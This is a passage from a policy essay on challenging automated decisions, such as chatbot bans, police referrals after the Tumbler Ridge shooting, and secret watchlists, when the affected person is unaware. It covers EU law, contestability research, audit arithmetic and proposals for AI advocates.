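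Google stood by its decision. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, and it had also flagged an older video of a child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought this must have been a private family moment. Hill found a father in Houston who had also photographed his son for a doctor. Google kept him out of his account too after the police cleared him.

The reviewers could not tell from a picture that a nurse had asked for it. Mark's word alone was not enough, because an abuser might also claim to have taken a picture for a doctor. But Mark could have shown Google his messages to the clinic, and the police had already checked his account.

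Later in 2022, Google promised to give users more detail about why it had suspended them and to accept documents from the police or independent professionals in appeals. These changes would make it easier for other parents to explain what happened. They would not have been enough for Mark, who had already sent Google a police report, unless reviewers also had to give such documents weight.

### Tumbler Ridge

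On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). She then killed herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Software had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered telling the police but did not, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

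No appeal could have corrected this mistake, because Van Rootselaar had no reason to complain about OpenAI's decision not to report her, and the people in danger did not know about it.

Accounts differ on whether the reviewers misjudged the risk or their superiors overruled them. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders refused. Other lawsuits blame the company's global affairs team, and OpenAI denies their claims (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

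OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for calling the police before the attack. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, a reviewer in 2025 had to find an imminent threat to others. Under the newer criteria, a user need not mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

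OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not say how many led to charges. It also did not give figures for earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria raised the number. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans.

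### Reporting more people, or fewer

The strongest reason to report more people is that a ban does little to stop an attack. Van Rootselaar used another account. The company may be the only one that knows about a plan, and potential victims can't protect themselves from a plan they haven't heard of. Therapists have faced the same problem. After a patient killed a student named Tatiana Tarasoff, California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Police can also combine a report with what they already know about the person's weapons or past threats, which a company's reviewers can't do.

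People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some of them are writing fiction, venting or describing thoughts they want to be rid of. If they expect a police report, they may stop talking about these things, and the chatbot can't calm them down or direct them to help. A police visit can go badly, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not automatically referring people who threaten only themselves to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Harvey (2026), the privacy commissioner investigating Tumbler Ridge, made a broader case in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* for control over personal information, which he described as "what we're thinking about and want to share with someone".

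Suppose a company bans 10,000 users in a year for violent conversations, and five of them will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, it reports 50 users to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, it reports 1,000, including four of the five. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks, but it also sends them to 947 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

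Whether the looser rule is justified depends heavily on what the police do. I think most people would accept it if an officer starts by phoning the person or talking to their family, but it is much harder to defend if a report usually leads to an arrest. The company has little control over this, especially abroad. In one case OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI told the Brazilian government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or had been playing a part in a story. Companies should send the whole conversation, since doing so takes almost no extra effort.

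### Whether European law covers chatbots

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of some online services the right to be given reasons and to appeal. A user's rights depend on the type of service, and one product can belong to several types. The definitions in the table come from the text published by the Council of the EU (2022).

| Type of service | Definition | What it owes a banned user |
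| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting service | Stores information that users provide, at their request | Clear and specific reasons |
| Online platform | A hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public | Reasons, a free internal complaint, and access to an outside dispute body |
| Online search engine | Lets users search, in principle, all websites | Nothing extra for being a search engine |

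Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons when it suspends or ends a user's account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. Under Article 20, a platform must accept complaints for at least six months and cannot leave decisions on them to software alone. Small companies are exempt from the platform duties.

ChatGPT resembles a hosting service because it stores conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it is one, and that it also resembles a platform because users can publish customized versions of it. Ordinary conversations are private, though, so someone whom OpenAI bans over one can make a good case for a right to reasons but a weaker case for a right to appeal.

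On August 31, 2026, the EU put ChatGPT in its most strictly regulated category of search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to public security and fundamental rights, among other things. This does not give individual users an appeal, but it might help banned users as a group if OpenAI has to examine how often it bans people wrongly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the risk assessment must cover the chat function, but the question is open.

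The companies differ on which parts of their services they treat as covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI includes the ordinary chat interface in its DSA report but says only that users may challenge "certain" decisions. Anthropic says that only some aspects of its Claude.ai service fall under the law. It also has too few European users for the strictest duties, which start at 45 million a month.

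Even users with the full set of rights may not get a real review. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that handles disputes with social media companies, received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and more than 12,000 were within its scope, according to RTÉ. But in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the companies did not provide the content that the centre needed to judge the decision, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Such bodies also cannot force a company to restore an account. Chatbot users could be better placed than social media users to get a review if they can supply the conversation themselves. Anthropic lets people it has banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, which Mark could not do.

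Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, even if the crime has not happened yet. In Europe, a company in OpenAI's position in June 2025 might therefore have had a legal duty to report, if its suspicion was strong enough. Article 18 does not require the company to tell the user.

### Who can be told, and when

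| Person | When a company could tell them | How they could challenge the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned user | At once, with reasons | Appeal to the company, and sometimes to an outside body |
| User reported to the police | Once the police no longer need secrecy | Answer the police, then ask the company to correct its records |
| Person named in someone else's conversation | Often never, because the company does not know how to reach them | No appeal; in Europe, a request to see their data |

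Companies have little reason to hide a ban, since the user will notice it. They may need to withhold details that would help a spammer avoid detection, or delay a ban while the police collect evidence. In most cases they could quote the message that broke the rule.

Telling people they have been reported to the police could lead them to attack sooner or destroy evidence. While an investigation is open, a company may therefore have to refuse to confirm or deny a report to anyone who asks, as intelligence agencies do. Secrecy is less useful once officers have spoken to the person. In an emergency, Canada's federal privacy law lets an organization disclose personal information without consent but sensibly requires it to tell the person in writing without delay. A separate provision for suspected crimes does not require notice, so a company can avoid giving it by relying on that provision instead.

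A better rule would require the company to tell the user about the report after a set time, perhaps 90 days, unless the police ask for longer. The police should also tell the company how the case ended. Otherwise the company can't learn from its false alarms, and its reviewers may go on treating a cleared user as dangerous. The company also needs a way to reach the user that doesn't depend on the closed account.

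The person with no account has the fewest options. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that her former husband is planning to shoot his colleagues, and OpenAI reports him to the police. He may be dangerous, or she may be lying or mistaken. He never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and the DSA gives rights to reasons and appeals to users. European data protection law lets him ask what a company holds about him, but he would first have to suspect that it holds something. The DSA lets anyone report illegal content, but he would have to know about the content. Even then, the reporting form may not help much. OpenAI left 19 of 20 test reports unanswered in 2025, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, though these concerned harmful answers from ChatGPT, not accusations against a person.

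The people who pass the accusation on are best able to protect the accused man. OpenAI's reviewers could mark it as a user's claim about another person, and give the police the full conversation and the user's identity so that officers can question the accuser first. If the accused man is the one in danger, the police can warn him, which OpenAI cannot do when it has only a first name from a transcript.

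## Building contestation into an AI system when the affected person is missing

A man whose former wife accuses him in a chatbot conversation cannot object to a report he has never heard of, so the company has to build any protections for him into its procedure beforehand.

Since at least 2008, researchers have studied how to make automated decisions open to challenge. Most of their proposals start with somebody who knows about a decision and objects to it, but several can work if someone other than the affected person objects.

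### Research on contestable AI

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that American agencies had let software make decisions about welfare and air travel without the safeguards that bind officials. She proposed that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so that the agency can give the person proper reasons. Another part of her remedy depends on a hearing. She proposed that hearing officers learn how readily people trust computers, and that they explain in detail why they relied on one.

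Citron also wanted agencies to test the software, before and during use, with made-up cases that have known answers and stand in for claimants. Colorado's benefits software seems to have applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients, and testing one made-up patient would have exposed this before a real one complained. But tests that catch wrong rules do not catch wrong facts about a real person, so they would not have shown that Walter Barry was not a fugitive.

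*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, because American proposals relied mostly on regulating systems in advance. It examines existing procedures for handling disputes in bulk. In credit card disputes, the cardholder sees the charge on a bill, but Europe's "right to be forgotten" involves a missing party. A person can ask Google to drop a page from the results for their name, and the page's author usually has no say. European privacy regulators have advised search engines against routinely telling the author.

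The 2024 Lawfare recommendations call for agencies to tell the public about a system before adopting it, so that outsiders can challenge it before it decides about anyone. This protects people who will never be notified of a decision. The recommendations otherwise depend on affected people or their representatives coming forward. They advise agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a sign of flaws, which does not work for a secret system.

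*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems. An organization with such a right could challenge a system without first identifying someone it had harmed. American federal courts would probably still require the organization to show standing, as they required of the people who sued TransUnion.

### Contestation, explanation and recourse

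Three papers from 2026 distinguish contestation from explanation and recourse, which people often confuse with it. An explanation gives someone the reasons for a decision. Recourse gives them a way to get a better decision next time, such as paying off a loan. Contesting a decision means claiming that it was wrong.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. The paper notes that the affected person then has to find the error, whereas developers have to show that the model is reliable overall. If the affected person is missing, nobody looks for errors in their case unless the institution does.

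*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. In the resolved cases, people who obtained evidence about how the system had treated them won 101 of 109, and those without such evidence won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. The four people who had detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

Stewart warns that these figures do not show that evidence causes success, since lawyers take cases they can prove. The coding makes this problem worse because a single researcher did it and counted people who could make a specific, testable claim as having partial evidence. A case could therefore be coded as having evidence partly because it was strong. All 168 cases also had a challenger, so they provide no evidence about people who never knew there was a decision.

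Stewart proposes letting people test the system with altered versions of their own case. In his example, a 58-year-old woman scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference. For fraud detection and national security, licensed representatives would run the tests. Using representatives could also work for people who are unaware, provided someone appoints them without waiting for a request.

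Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what evidence should overturn a decision. Suppose an agency lists people who it thinks are probably threats. In their notation, it lists someone when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data it holds on the person, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that they are a threat, and τ is the cutoff. The data may be wrong, and so may the model. Even with correct data and a perfect model, some people above the cutoff will be harmless.

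Common explanation methods show only that a model makes errors on cases similar to the person's. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three types of evidence that they think should reverse the decision itself. They assume that the person will present this evidence, but some of it is available without the person. The examples in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Example | Who could find it if the person is missing |
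| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good models disagree | Two models with the same accuracy score a man 0.81 and 0.44, and the cutoff is 0.70 | Anyone with the file and both models |
| Wrong data | The phone number in his file belonged to somebody else until March | An auditor who checks the phone company's records |
| Overlooked facts | He met the suspect once, to buy a car | Usually only the man, the seller or a relative |

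*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats contestation as a dialogue that the affected person starts. Each side answers the other's arguments, and the side that runs out of strong replies loses. That is reasonable when both sides are present, but a person who stopped replying because they had moved house or gone to prison would lose by default, much as people in Michigan did.

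### What European law requires

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them if a contract requires them, the person consents or a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the organization must let the person involve a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorized by law, which include most of those made by governments, the safeguards depend on that law.

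An agency cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA was itself a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. But Stewart points out that the court did not address whether people may test the scoring system.

The GDPR does not cover police work or national security. A separate directive covers the police. If they refuse to show someone the data they hold about that person, the directive lets the person ask a privacy regulator to check it on their behalf. This helps people when officials are hiding something from them, but they have to ask first.

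Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously harms them. They can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems that run critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it further. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

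Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act. The European Union attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the main duties for the types of systems Article 86 covers now begin on December 2, 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* lists law enforcement systems among these systems.

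The postponed duties include keeping logs and telling people that such a system helped decide their case, so until December 2027 people may have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell them that a system was used. The postponed part also contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An agency could therefore argue that the right to an explanation is postponed too.

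*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) is the EU ruling that bears most directly on secret screening. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the law under which airlines hand over passenger records for the police to screen. The Court of Justice upheld the EU directive behind the law but interpreted it narrowly. Police may compare passengers with criteria that people have set in advance, but may not use self-learning systems that can change those criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

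The court's reasoning was largely about contestation. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may have no effective remedy in court. The judges allowed the police to withhold the criteria from the passenger at first, but required that a court be able to examine them. They also required a human check of each match and noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

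A model that developers train, test and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so it may be compatible with the ruling. But it can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, and the court's concern about remedies applies to both.

### What to record when the decision is made

Several years can pass between a decision and the first chance to challenge it. Saad bin Khalid learned in 2022 that the case against him rested partly on an interview from 2012. If an agency wants a decision to be open to challenge after so long, it has to save the evidence at the start.

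The Lawfare recommendations require that the same inputs produce the same result when someone challenges a decision. For an AI system, this means saving at least:

- the data as it stood that day, with the source and age of each item;
- the exact version of the model, its settings and any instructions it received;
- the result and the cutoff;
- the name of the official who approved it, and that official's own reasons;
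- every body that received the result, so that a correction can follow it.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one rerun may not be enough. If an advocate runs a file 20 times and the model recommends listing the person 11 times, the original listing was close to a coin toss, and the agency should set it aside unless other evidence supports it. A software company may withdraw a model after a year or two, so the agency's contract needs to guarantee access to the old version. Stewart proposes keeping logs for three years, which is too short for lists on which people stay for a decade. The agency should keep the record for as long as the listing lasts, and afterwards until the person has learned of it and had time to sue.

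If the agency withholds notice, an official should write down the reason at the time. The reason should be specific enough for a reviewer to check and should show when secrecy should end, as in "She would empty an account that we expect to freeze by June 30." "The subject may destroy evidence" is too general, because it could apply to almost anyone. A second official, who did not make the decision, should approve the reason. The agency should not let a language model draft these reasons, because a model can write a plausible one for anybody.

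The listing and the secrecy each need a review date. When the date for secrecy passes, notice should go out unless an official renews the secrecy with new reasons. If officials do nothing, the affected person then benefits, as happens after a recommendation by the UN Ombudsperson. Letting the listing itself lapse is riskier, as with UN sanctions, so a missed review could instead send the file to an outside reviewer, who must decide within a month.

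Reviews take a lot of staff time. An agency that lists 6,000 people and reviews each file twice a year, at an hour per review, needs 12,000 hours of work a year, or between seven and eight full-time staff.

### An invented audit of 6,000 listings

In a hypothetical case, 300 of the 6,000 people find out and complain. The agency removes the 90 (30%) whose listings prove wrong. Independent auditors then draw 200 files at random from the other 5,700 and find 20 wrong listings.

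The auditors found errors in 10% of their sample, which suggests about 570 wrong listings among the people who did not complain. The sample is small, so the estimate needs a margin. The usual formula for a 95% margin gives

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

or about 240 people. The hidden errors probably number between 330 and 810.

| How the agency estimates its errors | Wrong listings among 6,000 |
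| --- | --- |
| It counts the complaints that succeeded | 90 |
| It assumes that every listing is as bad as those people complained about | 1,800 |
| It adds the audit's estimate to the successful complaints | About 660 |

If the agency relies on complaints alone, it can underestimate or overestimate its errors. Counting only successful complaints misses six out of seven errors, while applying the 30% rate from complaints to everyone gives nearly three times the true number. Applying the No Fly List's removal rate to everyone on it could cause a similar overestimate.

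Auditors miss mistakes that only the affected person could point out. To estimate how many, the agency could give them the 90 files that complaints showed to be wrong, as they stood before anyone complained, mixed in with sound ones. If the auditors spot only 54 of the 90 errors, or 60%, they probably caught a similar share of the errors in the random sample. The estimate of hidden errors then rises from 570 to about 950, assuming that the auditors do not also mark sound listings as wrong. This figure is rough, because mistakes that people complain about may be easier or harder to see than others.

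An audit can also show which files to recheck next. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors came from out-of-date phone records, and 900 of the 5,700 listings relied on such records. Rechecking those 900 files should uncover roughly 430 wrong listings, about three-quarters of the estimated total, with less than a sixth of the work of rechecking everything.

The agency should publish the estimated error rate even if the list stays secret. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept power over them when they can see the rules, follow the reasons and get an impartial review. A secret list hides most of this from outsiders, but a published error rate would at least let them judge whether the review finds errors.

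### Reviewers who agree with the software

An audit or a human check does little if the reviewer accepts the software's answer without question, a tendency called automation bias. Citron cites studies in which people who had learned about this bias scrutinized software more closely.

More recent evidence suggests that training is not enough. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six medical cases after 20 hours of training in how to use AI. For half of them, the language model's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm from the errors, but it did not prevent it.

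In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI model. Without the model, or with an unbiased one, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the model favored one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The participants were volunteers in an online experiment, and professional reviewers might do better. But the volunteers could see the candidates' résumés, whereas an analyst checking a secret list may have only the data the model used.

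An agency can reduce the problem by making reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the software's. This takes longer and removes some of the savings from automation, so it may be practical only for decisions with serious consequences or for a random sample of cases.

The agency can also measure how much reviewers defer to the AI system by adding invented files with known errors to their work. If reviewers catch 12 of 40, the agency knows that they miss most errors of that kind. It learns this without waiting for an outside complaint or harming a real person.

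### An AI model as advocate

A lawyer who spent five hours on each of 6,000 files would need 30,000 hours, or nearly 19 years of full-time work. Courts appoint special advocates for far smaller numbers of people. A language model could read every file and argue against every listing at a small fraction of the cost.

Some of the work suits software. A model with access to all the files could routinely search for contradictions, such as the one a British special advocate happened to notice when the same false passport appeared in two cases. It could also list old records, doubtful translations and innocent explanations for a human advocate to pursue.

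In 2020, Elkin-Koren, a law professor in Israel, proposed a public AI system that would automatically contest an online platform's decisions to remove content, without a user having to complain. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) developed the broader idea of building contestation into the design of speech moderation.

Experiments on AI debate give some reason for optimism. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged disputed factual claims on topics such as Covid-19. They were up to 10% more accurate when two AI systems argued opposite sides than when a single system advised them. But both systems could use published evidence, which an absent person's advocate often lacks.

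A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so an agency can't solve the problem by buying the advocate model from another supplier.

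If two models make the same mistakes, the second could catch far fewer of the first's errors than its test results suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model wrongly lists 100 people, and that the second caught 70% of errors when the agency tested it on other files. If the two models made mistakes independently, the second would catch about 70 of the 100. But suppose 60 of the errors come from something both models misread, such as a common way of spelling Arabic names in English. If the second model catches 10% of those and 70% of the other 40, it finds only 34.

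Giving the advocate different information would probably help more than giving it a different model. It could have travel records, court files or statements from relatives that the first model did not have. A human should gather the statements, for the reasons that apply to special advocates, and should decide which of the advocate's arguments to submit. Without that selection, the reviewer will receive 6,000 fluent objections, many of them on behalf of people who belong on the list, and will soon stop reading them.

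The advocate must also be independent of the agency. An agency that writes the advocate's instructions can weaken it with a few words, such as telling it to raise only "significant" objections. A court or an independent office should control the instructions and regularly test the advocate on files with known errors.

### Stopping the system and paying for mistakes

Auditors and advocates who can only recommend changes depend on the agency to act. An outside body should therefore be able to suspend a listing while it checks the file, unless the agency shows that suspension would put someone in danger. The outside body should also be able to order the agency to remove a listing.

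It needs a similar power over the system as a whole, with the trigger fixed in advance so that the agency cannot decide afterwards that a 10% error rate is acceptable. Suppose the rule is to stop adding names if the error rate is very probably above 5%. In the invented audit, the lower end of the estimate was 330 people, or 5.8% of those who had not complained, so the system would have to stop adding names. The Lawfare recommendations call for an "off-ramp", a way to stop using automated decisions if a system turns out not to be contestable enough, but acknowledge that this is very hard to do after an agency has spent a lot of money on development.

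A correction must reach everyone who received the wrong result. Otherwise an airline, a bank or a foreign government may go on treating the person as a suspect after the agency has cleared them.

When an audit finds a wrong listing, the agency should work out what it owes and try to deliver it without waiting for a claim. If it can't find the person, it can hold the money for them or their heirs. If a payment would reveal secret information, the agency can delay it until the information is no longer secret.

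The agency could also pay into a fund for each hidden error the audit estimates, and the fund could pay for the advocates. At $500 per error, 570 errors would cost the agency $285,000 a year until it fixed them. The charge would give the agency a reason to correct errors that nobody has complained about. It would also give the agency a reason to pressure the auditors, so their budget and jobs should be protected from the agency.

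### Cost and gaming

Citron pointed out that the cost-benefit test from *Mathews* works badly for software if a court looks at one person at a time. Suppose an expert charges $100,000 to examine a system, and a wrong listing costs the person listed $2,000. No single case justifies the expense. But if the examination uncovers a flaw behind 430 wrong listings, it prevents $860,000 of harm. It makes more sense to compare the cost of finding a flaw with the harm to everyone it affects, including those who will never complain.

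Dangerous people may try to use these procedures to learn how to avoid detection. Stewart would limit each person to 50 test queries, which may stop one applicant from working out how a hiring system makes decisions. The limit works less well against a group, because 20 members could pool the results of 1,000 queries. For secret lists, therefore, only a cleared representative should run the tests, and the client should not see the scores. The client will still learn something if the listing ends.

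Hostile groups could also flood the agency with complaints, which a language model can write in seconds. The Lawfare recommendations describe a similar risk from bots that swamp public consultations. The agency could ask people to prove their identity before it investigates, but this would exclude some who are abroad or in hiding. A random audit is much harder to disrupt because extra complaints do not change which files the auditors draw.

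Agencies can also game the process. Stewart warns that an organization could make its system behave well on test inputs and differently on real ones, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Unannounced tests with unusual inputs would make this harder. An agency could also keep its measured error rate low by choosing an auditor who shares its assumptions, so a court or legislature should choose the auditor.

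### When not to use a system

Some decisions should not be automated even with these checks. Citron advises against automating rules that let people plead circumstances software cannot anticipate, or rules that say an official "may" do something. That advice is more important when the person is missing, because nobody will tell the official about those circumstances.

An agency should also ask whether an auditor could ever find out that a decision was wrong. An auditor can check whether a phone changed hands or whether someone was in Leeds on a certain day. A prediction that a person will become violent is much harder to check. If the person never becomes violent, the prediction may have been wrong, or the restrictions may have worked. An audit of such predictions mostly tests whether officials followed their own procedure. A system that makes these predictions might reasonably help decide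 whom an officer should talk to, but it should not be the main reason for freezing someone's money or taking away their citizenship while they have no chance to answer.

The acceptable error rate also depends on the possible harm. A wrong flag that leads to one extra bag search does little damage, even if five out of six flags are false. If a decision could kill someone, even a small error rate is hard to accept. The agency then needs a human with enough time to establish the case for acting from evidence that does not come from the system. If there is no time, the agency should not use the system's flag in place of that evidence.

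Software can still be useful in these cases if the agency uses it to point out doubtful evidence but not to accuse people. It could flag a building whose record is ten years old, or a listing that depends on a single informant, and send the file to a reviewer. If the software is wrong, the reviewer wastes an hour, but the affected person is no worse off.
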